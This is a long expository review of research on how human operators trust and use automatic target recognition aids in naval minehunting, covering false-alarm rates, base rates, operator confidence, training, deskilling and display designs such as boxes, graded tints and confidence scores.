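An experiment for a US Army laboratory suggests that operators may not notice when an ATR makes their performance worse, so they may not know to ask for a different threshold or switch it off. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) studied augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view of the world. They wanted to help soldiers, but their 140 participants were students and online workers, who searched for tanks in computer-generated grassland on ordinary screens. An aid marked tanks with an icon. For one group, its only errors were leaving tanks unmarked, and for the other, placing icons above houses. Everyone used six versions of the aid, ranging from 25 to 100 per cent reliable.

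When icons were missing, people searched for longer and found the tanks themselves, so they were never less accurate than they were without the aid. But even a fairly small number of false icons made people miss more tanks than they did alone, although the aid correctly marked every tank. People who saw false icons also spent less time on each scene as the aid got worse. Overall, they were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose aid left some tanks unmarked, and the effect was strongest for distant tanks.

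The two kinds of aid affected trust and reported workload to a similar extent across the levels of reliability, so it would have been hard to tell from a questionnaire that one aid was much more harmful than the other. People who performed better reported feeling more drained, probably because they had kept searching.

The design probably exaggerates the harm from false alarms, because the two groups had different numbers of tanks to find. With the least reliable aid, the group with missing icons had 36 tanks, 27 of them unmarked, while the group with false alarms had 9 tanks and 27 wrongly marked houses. Tanks were therefore rarest where false alarms were most common, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Having fewer tanks to click on could also explain some of the shorter search times.

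As false alarms became more frequent, participants in the study by Monfort and colleagues became more willing to accept false icons and less willing to accept true ones. Monfort and colleagues call the first change a rise in compliance, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, and the second a fall in reliance. But both are responses to an alarm, so in the usual terms both concern compliance. Together, these changes suggest that participants got worse at telling true alarms from false ones, perhaps because they had partly given up, as Monfort and colleagues suspect.

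### What rarity does to an alarm

All these experiments used targets that were far more common than mines are at sea. To see how much this matters, let b be the base rate, h the ATR's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. The positive predictive value is then:

PPV = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f].

For the liberal ATR, with one mine in 100 contacts, this gives

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.24) = 0.036.

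The table applies the same calculation to other base rates, and the last column shows how often a mine is present when the liberal ATR raises no alarm.

| Contacts that are mines | Strict ATR: alarms that are mines | Liberal ATR: alarms that are mines | Liberal ATR: unmarked contacts that are mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 87% | 79% | 12% |
| 1 in 10 | 42% | 29% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.2% | 3.6% | 0.13% |
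| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

When mines are rare, even much better software can leave most alarms false. Suppose one contact in 100 is a mine and an ATR finds 90 per cent of the mines. For half its alarms to be right, it could raise false alarms on only 0.9 per cent of the harmless contacts. That requires a d′ of about 3.6, whereas the simulated ATR had a d′ of 2. The base rate also depends on the place as much as on the enemy. A National Academies study of American naval mine warfare lists the density of harmless mine-like objects on the bottom among the conditions that affect minehunting, so operators could find the same software tolerable in one channel and exasperating in the next.

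In Knocton and colleagues' experiment, a drop from 87 to 79 per cent left trust unchanged, which is not very surprising. Operators at sea might respond quite differently, because with the liberal ATR and one mine in 100 contacts, all the alarms in a run of 20 would be false nearly half the time. Even with aids that researchers built to be prone to false alarms, far more of the alarms were right, 56 per cent in Dixon and colleagues' experiment and 60 per cent in Wiczorek and Meyer's.

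Complying with an alarm also means something different when mines are rare. In the laboratory, participants complied by declaring that a mine was present, which was usually correct because half the images contained one. At sea, an operator can comply by sending a vehicle to inspect a contact, even while believing it is probably a rock. That is often sensible, because a contact marked by the liberal ATR is over 25 times as likely to be a mine as an unmarked one.

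For similar reasons, applying general reliability limits to minehunting is risky. Onnasch and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon, in which people did worse with an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable than with no aid. If one contact in 100 is a mine, the liberal ATR classifies 76 per cent of contacts correctly and the strict one 88 per cent, but software that never raised an alarm would classify 99 per cent correctly while missing every mine.

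### Professionals who live with false alarms

Air traffic controllers offer some evidence of how trained people respond to frequent false alarms. Their software warns them when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records of 497 such alerts at five American centres and found that 47 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them more slowly, and they had often acted before the alert sounded.

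This is good evidence that the cry-wolf effect is not inevitable, because it comes from professionals at work. But controllers already watch the aircraft and can recognise a conflict without an alert, whereas an operator with thousands of sonar images to read may not have looked at a contact until the ATR marks it. The controllers' alerts were also right about half the time, which is much more often than an ATR's alarms would be on a seabed with few mines.

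*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examines a system closer to that extreme. Experts classified 313 of its conflict alerts, practically all of them, as false. In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said that false alerts increased their workload and 10 said that false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. These are the controllers' own impressions, and they don't show whether anyone was slower to respond to a real conflict.

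*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports that drivers in an experiment ignored warning sounds altogether once these included false alarms, whether the warnings were fairly reliable or not. In other driving studies, more false alarms had little effect on how often people complied. In one, false alarms even had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real danger.

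Frequent errors don't always make people ignore a computer's advice. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants used software that marked suspicious areas to help them search images for rare cancers. They missed far fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but relied on its marks so much that they tended to miss cancers elsewhere in the image. Wrong marks also led them to report more cancers that were not there.

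Airport screeners showed a milder version of this problem. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed how 99 professional screeners performed when software marked possible explosives in X-ray images of bags. Twenty-four per cent of the bags contained prohibited items, and 48 of the software's 80 alarms were correct. The screeners accepted correct alarms far more often than false ones. They also found at least 90 per cent of the explosives, although the software marked only 75 per cent, so they were still searching for themselves.

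Screeners whose software marked harmless objects in bags that also held a knife had a miss rate for knives about 8 percentage points higher than those who met only ordinary false alarms. Trust in the software was low in every group, at about 3 out of 7, and did not differ with the kind of error. On sonar, the equivalent would be a box around a rock while a mine elsewhere in the image is left unmarked. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alarms to do more harm at real checkpoints, where prohibited items are much rarer.

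They recommend that screeners send every bag with an explosives alarm to a second search, even if they think the alarm is false, and still check the image for anything the software missed. This rule would prevent screeners from ignoring a true alarm because they had seen many false ones. It is practical at an airport because the false-alarm rate is low and a second search is quick. If a navy applied the same rule to the liberal ATR on a seabed where one contact in 100 is a mine, it would have to inspect about 27 contacts for every mine it found.

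## How experience, expertise and confidence shape trust

Most experiments on false alarms and misses last an hour or two, and most participants have never used the aid before. A naval operator may work with the same ATR for years, which is long enough to learn how it tends to behave and to form a firm opinion of their own skill. Both probably affect whether the operator uses the ATR.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

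One common account is that people compare their trust in an aid with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is higher. Wiczorek and Meyer examine this "confidence vs. trust hypothesis" in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. People with a good alarm system often detect less than the alarm would by itself, and under this hypothesis the reason may be that they overrate their own ability or underrate the alarm. An overconfident operator needs to see their own misses, while a distrustful one needs to see the ATR's record.

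An operator who follows either their own judgment or the automatic target recognition (ATR) system on each contact, whichever they trust more, discards the evidence from the other. They would therefore not get the most out of the ATR even if they judged the reliability of both perfectly.

The account also seems to fit some decisions better than others. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* distinguishes aids that are always present from aids that people can turn on and off. A small body of research suggests that trust and self-confidence together affect whether people turn an aid on, while its accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not. When the aid is always present, accuracy, difficulty and past experience all matter. Minehunters face both situations, since they may be able to switch the ATR off for a whole watch, or leave it on and decide about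 each box. If the research carries over, a navy can't expect operators who have switched the ATR off to start using it again when the software improves, because they won't see the improvement.

In one experiment, participants could hand a tracking task over to an automatic system. Those who trusted the system more used it more, but the link was weaker when their self-confidence was low. An operator who doubts their own judgement may accept an ATR's advice even if they don't trust it much, because they have nothing better to go on.

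### Expecting the machine to be faultless

Psychologists call the expectation that automatic systems don't make mistakes the "perfect automation schema". People who hold it lose trust quickly once they see an error, although they would forgive a colleague for the same one. Obvious errors are the most damaging, because catching one lowers the person's trust in the aid and raises their self-confidence. If an ATR draws a box around a boulder that any trained operator would recognise, the operator may conclude that the ATR is useless everywhere, even on flat sand, where it may outperform them.

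*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an early experiment by Lee and Moray that much of this work builds on. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and could set its two pumps and heater each to manual or automatic control. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and fell when it failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust recovered soon after each failure, so a visible failure need not damage it permanently. But the participants could see that the pump was working again, whereas a minehunting crew often can't see whether an ATR is right.

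People also judge an aid by the results they get with it. In a picture-recognition task of 40 trials, a wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant's first answer, given without the aid, had been wrong. An ATR should therefore gain the most trust when it marks a mine that the operator missed.

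### Two advisers in a simulated minehunt

An experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada tested several of these ideas with sonar images (Barnhart, Knocton, Hunter, Dithurbide and Neyedli, 2023, as listed in Neyedli, 2025). Fifty students, aged about 20 on average, looked for mines in 340 images. For each image, they gave a first impression, saw advice from an ATR and from a "co-commander", and then gave a final answer. They had met the supposed co-commander, a member of the research team who then went into the next room, but the computer generated all the advice.

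The ATR was wrong on about 31 per cent of the images in both groups. In one group, it produced false alarms on 25 per cent of images and misses on 5.6 per cent, and the researchers reversed these figures for the other group. The co-commander was wrong on 27 per cent, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Participants received feedback only during training. They filled in questionnaires on trust and self-confidence before the main task and after each of its three blocks.

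In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, Knocton (2020) found that trust in the ATR fell as the experiment went on, and that the kind of error made no detectable difference. This goes against the usual view, which Knocton also started from, that many false alarms lower trust. The perfect automation schema fits better, because trust in the co-commander did not fall even though the co-commander was wrong nearly as often. However, an error rate of 31 per cent may be enough to make people lose trust in an aid. In an earlier experiment, trust declined steadily when an aid was right 70 per cent of the time, but not when it was right 80 or 90 per cent.

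The ATR's errors seem to have affected participants' confidence in themselves and their trust in the co-commander. In the group with few false alarms, self-confidence rose from block to block, while in the other group it did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that participants found mines the ATR had missed and gave themselves the credit. The group with few false alarms also trusted the co-commander more, perhaps because the co-commander sometimes pointed to those mines as well. The trust result is fragile because it was only just statistically significant and the comparison included the questionnaire from before the main task. If experience had caused the gap between the groups, the gap should have grown after that questionnaire, but it did not grow significantly.

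If people weigh trust against self-confidence, the students who saw few false alarms from the ATR should have relied on it less by the end, since their trust in it had fallen while their self-confidence had risen. Making an ATR stricter to protect operators' trust could then lead a navy's operators to use it less. The researchers recorded whether participants changed their first answers, which would test this prediction, but left those data for a separate publication. Neyedli's publication list contains no such paper.

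When an operator has two advisers who disagree about whether there is a mine, one of them must agree with the operator, which gives the operator's view a two-to-one majority. An operator who followed the majority would therefore change their mind only if both advisers disagreed with them.

### Learning how reliable an aid is

An ATR's accuracy changes when the vehicle moves from sand to boulders, possibly without anyone telling the operator. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) used data from three earlier experiments with 240 Australian students to study how people keep up with such changes. The students sorted vessels on a sea chart into six types, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. After each vessel they learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification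 would be correct.

In one experiment, the aid was right about the first 40 vessels 90 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other. The researchers then changed this to 75 per cent for both groups over the next 80 vessels, without announcing it. A student who gave every vessel equal weight would have finished with an estimate of 80 per cent in the first group or 70 per cent in the second. Across the experiments, people's estimates moved slowly towards the aid's true reliability but never quite reached it. Their estimates also depended heavily on whether the aid had just been right or wrong.

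A simple learning rule has both properties. If R is the current estimate, and the outcome is 1 when the aid is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

new R = R + α(outcome − R).

The learning rate α determines how much weight each outcome gets. With α at 0.1 and an estimate of 90 per cent, one error lowers the estimate to 81 per cent, while one success raises it to 91. The error moves the estimate nine times as far, although the learning rate is the same for both. Failures damage trust more than successes build it, perhaps partly because people expected success.

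The same rule gives a less pessimistic forecast when most alarms are false. An operator who has learned that 4 per cent of alarms are mines would raise that estimate to nearly 14 per cent after one confirmed mine, and about a dozen false alarms would bring it back to 4 per cent.

The version of the model that best fitted the students' behaviour runs a slow and a fast learning rule in parallel. In this model, people normally rely on the slow estimate but switch to the fast one when the slow one has been badly wrong. Strickland and colleagues also found large differences between individuals, so one operator may abandon an ATR after it performs badly for an hour on rocky ground, while another hardly changes how much they rely on it. The students all learned the correct answer within moments, which operators at sea rarely do.

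Without feedback, people can fail to notice that an aid has improved. The Dalhousie laboratory asked 98 people online to judge whether images contained more blue or orange, with an aid whose accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 images, or fell from 100 to 50. Trust declined in both groups. In a follow-up with 49 people, the aid started at 70 per cent and reached 100 by the fourth block of 50 images, and trust rose. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the two rising groups separately, and the group that started at 70 per cent oddly trusted the aid less at first. Still, a navy has little to gain by introducing an ATR before it works reasonably well and hoping that operators will notice the updates.

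Changes in trust also did not match changes in accuracy, so a trust questionnaire alone would have given the wrong impression of both groups. The group whose aid improved from 50 per cent became more accurate even as its trust fell, so its members were probably using some of the advice. The group whose aid started at 70 per cent trusted it more over time, yet stayed between 80 and 85 per cent accurate while the aid was perfect for 150 images in a row.

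### Radar analysts and cadets

There is much less evidence on trained people. In 2007, Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force on synthetic aperture radar images (*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*). Like sonar images, these look nothing like photographs. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, and a simulated automatic recognition system drew rectangles around some of them. The researchers told the analysts in advance whether 80, 50 or 33 per cent of the marked objects were targets. Each analyst also worked through matching images without the system.

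| Marked objects that were targets | Hit rate without ATR | Hit rate with ATR | False-alarm rate without ATR | False-alarm rate with ATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 33% | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The experts shifted their criterion in response to the information, reporting more objects of both kinds when the ATR was good and fewer when it was poor. The ATR's effect on sensitivity did not differ significantly between the three levels. It is unclear whether the ATR slightly raised or lowered sensitivity, because the published differences in d′ have the opposite sign to the values beside them.

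The last row is worrying for minehunting because experts with the poorest ATR missed nearly half the targets, against about a third when they worked alone. Being told that most marks were wrong apparently made them reject real targets they would otherwise have reported. Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts valid information about reliability, much as Knocton and colleagues do for false-alarm rates. But when mines are rare, only a few per cent of marks may be correct, and operators told only that figure might become even stricter about what they report. They would also need to know how much more likely a marked contact is to be a mine than an unmarked one.

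Allen and Kessel's report that some experienced minehunters switch their aids off is well known, but they don't say how many did so or how many mines those operators found afterwards. Later reports of widespread disuse in the industry also lack figures. We therefore can't tell whether the operators were being stubborn or were right to switch the aids off.

The newest military study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

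In the easier scenarios with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 and 18 per cent. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the AI had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way, while the description made little difference to the public. Yet both groups scored almost the same on a general measure of trust in AI.

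Kahn and colleagues also report that the groups were equally reluctant to follow correct advice, not following it in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably doesn't measure reluctance, because the cadets' total of 516 trials is about the number expected from all the easier scenarios with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with them. Many of the supposed rejections must therefore have been cases where a cadet had already given the right answer.

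Kahn and colleagues suggest military training as one possible reason for the cadets' lower error rate, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice trials right against the public's 52, and they knew more about AI. Their error rate was still lower after adjusting for both. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did and before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets had only five practice trials, so they were not experts at identifying aircraft.

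### Why novices and experts may go wrong in different ways

Novices might follow an ATR too readily because they can't tell a good alarm from a bad one, have little confidence in their own judgement and may assume that a navy wouldn't issue software that didn't work. Experts recognise the ATR's silly mistakes at once but rarely learn about the mines they overlooked themselves, so they know about many more of the software's errors than their own.

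The laboratory evidence is less consistent. Bartlett and McCarley found that students usually rely too little on an aid that is better than they are, while Setter's experts adjusted readily to what they were told. One reason is that the same habit can be over-reliance in one person and under-reliance in another. Suppose an ATR is right 84 per cent of the time and errs independently of the operator. If the operator alone is right 70 per cent of the time, the ATR is right in 69 per cent of their disagreements. If the operator is right 95 per cent of the time, the ATR is right in only 22 per cent of them. An operator who defers to the ATR in half of all disagreements therefore relies on it too little in the first case and far too much in the second.

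Professionals can reject good advice when the stakes are high. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting, under extreme stress, a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

### When switching the ATR off is justified

An operator may have good reason to switch an ATR off even if it finds mines that they miss, because checking its false alarms takes time. Suppose the operator searches every image in full and also checks every box, with a fixed number of hours available. Let q be the share of mines the operator finds alone in the images they read, and Q the share they find with the ATR. If checking false alarms adds a fraction k to the reading time, the operator gets through only 1/(1 + k) as many images. The ATR is worth having on if

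Q / (1 + k) > q, or k < Q/q − 1.

At its middle setting, Barngrover's ATR software found 96 per cent of the mines and raised about 1.6 false alarms per image. If reading an image takes a minute and rejecting a false alarm takes ten seconds, false alarms add 27 per cent to the reading time (k = 0.27). An expert who finds 90 per cent of the mines alone would find 99.6 per cent with the software, assuming independent errors, but that gain justifies a k of at most 0.11, so the expert should switch it off. A novice who finds 70 per cent alone should leave it on, because the gain justifies a k of up to 0.41. At the most liberal setting, with nearly ten false alarms per image, both should switch it off. At the strictest, the expert would do about equally well with or without it.

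The expert in this example is right to object to the ATR, but a stricter threshold would remove most of the objection. The calculation also depends on how short time is. If a crew has to clear a channel and can read every image with the ATR on, switching it off means missing more mines. If there are far too many images to read, the crew must either use the ATR as a filter or leave most of the seabed unexamined.

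Operators may misjudge q, however, which is the share of mines they find themselves. A person who finds 70 per cent of the mines but believes the figure is 90 will switch off an ATR they need, and their daily work is unlikely to reveal the mistake. The true figure probably also drops towards the end of a long watch, so an operator who was right to work without the ATR in the morning could need it by evening.

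### Training and the loss of skill

Practice images with known answers can show operators both the ATR's errors and their own. Seeing only the software's best performance may do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more over-reliance errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Explaining why an aid fails also seems to help people keep trusting it after an error. For instance, an instructor could show how a sphere half sunk in rippled sand loses its shadow, so that operators know where to search hardest themselves.

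A practice set must contain enough mines for the ATR to miss some. If an ATR overlooks one mine in ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that it will miss none in a set of 10, and a trainer would need 29 mines to be 95 per cent sure of at least one miss. At one mine per 100 contacts, a set with 29 mines would have 2,900 contacts. Trainers can shorten the exercise by raising the proportion of mines, but operators would then get used to alarms that are usually right and might lose trust in the ATR when they first search a real seabed. It would be safer to use two sets, one rich in mines to show what the ATR misses and one with a realistic proportion to show how often it raises false alarms. This approach would need to be tested in experiments with trained minehunters. Deminers on land can practise on buried targets, and a separate literature covers that training.

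Operators may also lose the ability to search without help. The clearest warning comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced software that marks possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22 per cent in the three months after. Patients were not randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups could explain some of the drop. But the task is close to the minehunter's, because both involve an expert searching images for something rare and easily overlooked.

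At sea, the risk of losing skill depends on how a navy divides the work between operators and software. An operator who spends the day judging contacts that the software has already filtered rarely searches a whole image, and sees few of the faint mines that the software scores low. That operator may stay good at rejecting rocks but get worse at finding mines in raw sonar. The crew would notice the loss when the software failed on an unfamiliar seabed and they had to search without it.

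Regular unaided searches of images containing planted mines would keep the skill in use and give each operator an up-to-date value of q, which they need before deciding whether to switch the ATR off.

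## How the display presents a detection

An operator who leaves the ATR on still has to interpret its output. The software calculates a score for each contact, which the display can show as a box, a shade of colour or a number, sometimes with a picture of the pixels that produced it. The display can also withhold the advice until the operator has judged the contact alone. Changing the display costs much less than buying a new sonar, so designers have often hoped it would correct over-reliance and under-reliance. Most experiments have been disappointing. The main exception is graded highlighting, which helped people search large images.

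### A box or a graded tint

A box shows only that a score passed the threshold. It should draw the operator's eye to the marked contact, but a contact just below the threshold gets no box, and the operator may search less carefully outside the boxes. Radiologists have long used similar marks. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) describes a 2001 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which marks helped radiologists when the software found 90 per cent of the abnormalities and made one false mark for every two images. With less accurate software, the radiologists did worse than with no software, mainly because they missed more of the unmarked abnormalities. Barngrover's sonar software came close to the accuracy of the software that helped, but only at its strictest setting.

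Kneusel and Mozer tested an alternative they call soft highlighting, which shades every part of the image according to the estimated probability that it contains a target. A doubtful contact gets a faint tint instead of nothing. All their participants were online workers. In the simplest tasks, they searched a grid of handwritten digits for the digit 2, and the display made likely 2s darker. Without shading, each extra digit in the grid added about 30 milliseconds to the search. Shading from a simulated classifier with a d′ of about 1 cut this to 21 milliseconds, and a d′ of about 2.6 cut it to 16, which suggests that the shading guided people's eyes. In another experiment, 41 people found targets faster with graded shades than with only two, dark for scores above 50 per cent and pale for the rest.

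The later experiments were closer to minehunting. Participants searched grey satellite photographs for a McDonald's restaurant, with help from a neural network trained to find such restaurants. The display either drew red boxes, about six per image, or tinted the image red.

| Task | Participants | Measure | No marks | Boxes | Tint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image had a restaurant, and people clicked until they found it | 84 | Wrong clicks per image | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
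| Two images in three had one, and a buzzer followed each wrong click | 90 | Restaurants found | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Two images in three had one, and people gave a single answer | 90 | Restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |

In the single-answer experiment, the pooled d′ was 1.90 without marks, 2.49 with boxes and 2.70 with the tint. The network alone scored about 2.0 or 2.2, depending on its threshold, so people using either display beat both the network and people working alone. The evidence that the tint beats boxes is weaker, because each person saw only 12 images of each kind and the difference in individual d′ just missed statistical significance. Both displays also led people to report more restaurants that weren't there.

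The tint was most useful for restaurants that the network had scored below 50 per cent, which therefore usually had no box. In the buzzer experiment, people found more of these with the tint than with boxes or no marks. The tint might also help people find a half-buried mine, since the software may give it a low but not negligible score.

But the tint also slowed people down on images without a restaurant, which they searched for 11.3 seconds with the tint and 9.6 with boxes. Nearly all sonar images are empty, so this matters more at sea than it did in the experiment. In the same number of hours, an operator using the tint would get through about 15 per cent fewer images than one using boxes. At the hit rates in the buzzer experiment, the operator using the tint would find 60 targets for every 63 found with boxes. The tint is therefore better suited to a channel that a crew must search completely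 than to a survey with more images than anyone can read.

On sonar, the tint should change the colour but not the brightness, because the operator needs the brightness to judge the highlight and shadow. Many ATRs would need changes before they could produce this tint. Kneusel and Mozer's network scored every part of the photograph, whereas an ATR with a prescreener scores only the cut-outs that the prescreener keeps, so anything discarded would stay untinted. No one knows how much experts would gain from the tint. Kneusel and Mozer leave that question open, though they write that experts typically reject boxes, and Allen and Kessel reported much the same of minehunters.

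### A yes or no, or a confidence score

A display can also print a score beside the box, which should let an operator readily accept the ATR's highest-scoring alarms and rely on their own judgement for the rest. Some navies already have such scores. SeeByte's *ATR System* lists the American, British, Dutch, Belgian, Australian and New Zealand navies among those the company has worked with to provide its software. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) System*, operators see a measure of how "mine-like" each contact is.

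In the 2017 dot experiments, showing the strength of the aid's evidence as a number did not help, possibly because the number was hard to interpret. The aid displayed values such as 2.14, and the instructions explained only that a higher value meant the aid was more likely to be right. Participants had no way of knowing that, given how the aid generated its values, 0.2 meant about a 65 per cent chance of being right and 1.0 about a 95 per cent chance.

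In 2019, Bartlett and McCarley therefore tried clearer formats in three experiments with an aid that was again right 93 per cent of the time. Some participants saw the raw value, and others saw a confidence rating or a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be under one answer than under the other. In the last experiment, the aid gave its confidence in words, with or without a graphic. Participants did about equally well with every format, but far worse than they could have done. Bartlett and McCarley concluded that changing the format was unlikely to improve performance dramatically.

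Participants in the 2017 experiments were right about 90 per cent of the time. They would have been right about 96 per cent of the time if they had followed the aid when its value was above 0.5 and used their own judgement when it was below. About two-thirds of the aid's errors should have come with a value below 0.5, although only one answer in seven had a value that low. A navy could teach operators a rule like this instead of hoping they will work it out from the display, but it would have to set the cutoff from tests on local seabed.

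Other research on graded advice has had mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley cite six earlier studies in which it helped and two in which it did not. In one of the six, possible target locations in a visual search task were ranked on five levels. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) had people use an automated adviser to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Displaying the adviser's confidence in each recommendation did not make people use the adviser more accurately.

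Grading may help people more with deciding where to look than with deciding what an object is. Kneusel and Mozer's participants had a large image to search, and the tint showed them where to start. Bartlett and McCarley's participants could already see the whole image and had to weigh a number against their own impression, which people do badly. If this explanation is right, graded scores should be more useful to an operator who searches whole sonar images than to one who reviews cut-outs one at a time.

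Ranking contacts by score can also influence experts in ways they may not notice. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a list of possible matches with the most similar print first. When researchers shuffled the list without changing the prints, the examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. An operator who works down a ranked list of contacts may likewise look too briefly at the lower ones.

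### Reliability on the screen

A confidence score applies to one contact, while a reliability display shows how often the software is right, either in general or under current conditions. The best-known military experiments are on combat identification, in which a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal to a person in the sights. If that person wears a working transponder, the device reports a friend. Otherwise it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

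Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied such a device in a simulated battlefield in 2009. People who knew how often "unknown" meant an enemy relied on the device more appropriately than people who had to find out for themselves. Bartlett and McCarley point out that the informed group still shifted their criteria too little, as people did in the dot experiments. Telling operators the false-alarm rate in advance had a similar but weaker effect in the simulated minehunt of Knocton and colleagues.

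A display can show changes in reliability during a mission, which a briefing can't. In 2011 Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared four displays that showed a target's identity and the device's current reliability. Each display showed reliability as either a pie chart or a random mesh of coloured pieces, placed either with the identity information or apart from it. People relied on the device more appropriately when the two were together. In a second experiment, where people saw only brief still scenes, the mesh gave them better sensitivity than the pie chart, mainly when reliability was low. So the position and form of a reliability figure can matter. The format of a confidence score made little difference to Bartlett and McCarley's participants, but the tasks differ too much to say why the results differ.

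For mines, choosing which figure to display is harder than choosing how to display it. On a seabed where one contact in 100 is a mine, the liberal ATR from the earlier examples finds 90 per cent of the mines and classifies 76 per cent of contacts correctly, but fewer than 4 per cent of its alarms are mines. All three figures are accurate, but an operator who sees only the detection rate may accept far too many alarms, and one who sees only the share of alarms that are mines may stop checking them.

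The figure for correct alarms also depends on the base rate, which a crew seldom knows. A more stable figure is the factor by which an alarm raises the odds of a mine. For the liberal ATR this is

0.90 / 0.24 = 3.75,

whether mines are common or rare, as long as the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. Few people reason easily in odds, so operators would need practice with it. The factor would also change between sand and boulders, and a display that didn't update it would need some other warning that the ATR had left familiar conditions.

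### Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

Most displays show the alarm and the image together. This saves time, but the alarm may influence what the operator sees. Showing the alarm only after the operator has judged the image should prevent this, and should also keep the operator searching areas the detector hasn't marked.

Kneusel and Mozer describe a 2004 experiment in which Zheng and colleagues tested both arrangements with radiologists. The radiologists did worse when the marks appeared with the image, chiefly on abnormalities the software had not marked. Marks that appeared after an initial reading had little effect.

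Outside radiology, order has mattered less. Bartlett and McCarley always showed the advice first, but they cite a 2006 study by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people depended on an aid about equally whether or not the advice came first. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley varied the timing of the advice in one of the baggage-screening experiments in *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance*, where people used the aid poorly overall.

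The operator can also decide when to see the advice. In some mammography systems, a radiologist selects a suspicious spot and the software then displays its score. According to Kneusel and Mozer, this method improved radiologists' judgements more than ordinary marks did. It may suit sonar classification, because the operator gets a second opinion where they are in doubt. But it can't reveal a mine that the operator never noticed, so the software would still need to mark high-scoring contacts that the operator had passed over.

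The rarer mines are, the larger the share of such reminders that will point to harmless objects. Suppose the operator finds 84 per cent of the mines, raises false alarms on 16 per cent of the harmless objects and errs independently of the liberal ATR. Among 1,000 contacts with 10 mines, the ATR would mark about 200 that the operator had dismissed, of which 1.4 on average would be mines. An operator who has to reconsider 200 contacts to find one or two mines could easily fall into the habit of confirming the first answer.

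An operator's first judgement, made without the ATR, is useful even if it doesn't change the final one. A program that merges the operator's answer with the ATR's output can treat the two as separate evidence only if the operator hasn't yet seen the alarm. If some of the images contain planted mines, first judgements also show how many mines the operator finds alone. A crew could collect them on a random sample of images and show alarms immediately on the others.

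### How a heat map is made

None of these displays shows why the ATR gave its answer. A neural network may have millions of adjustable parameters, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. Researchers therefore estimate afterwards which pixels influenced the score most, and usually present the result as a heat map, a coloured overlay on the image. A heat map resembles Kneusel and Mozer's tint, but it shows which parts of the image affected the network's answer rather than where a target is likely to be.

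One simple way to make a heat map is to hide part of the image, run the network again and see how much the score changes. Suppose a contact scores 0.90. Hiding its shadow lowers the score to 0.35, hiding its highlight lowers it to 0.70, and hiding a patch of sand beside it barely changes it. The heat map would then colour the shadow strongly, the highlight less strongly and the sand hardly at all.

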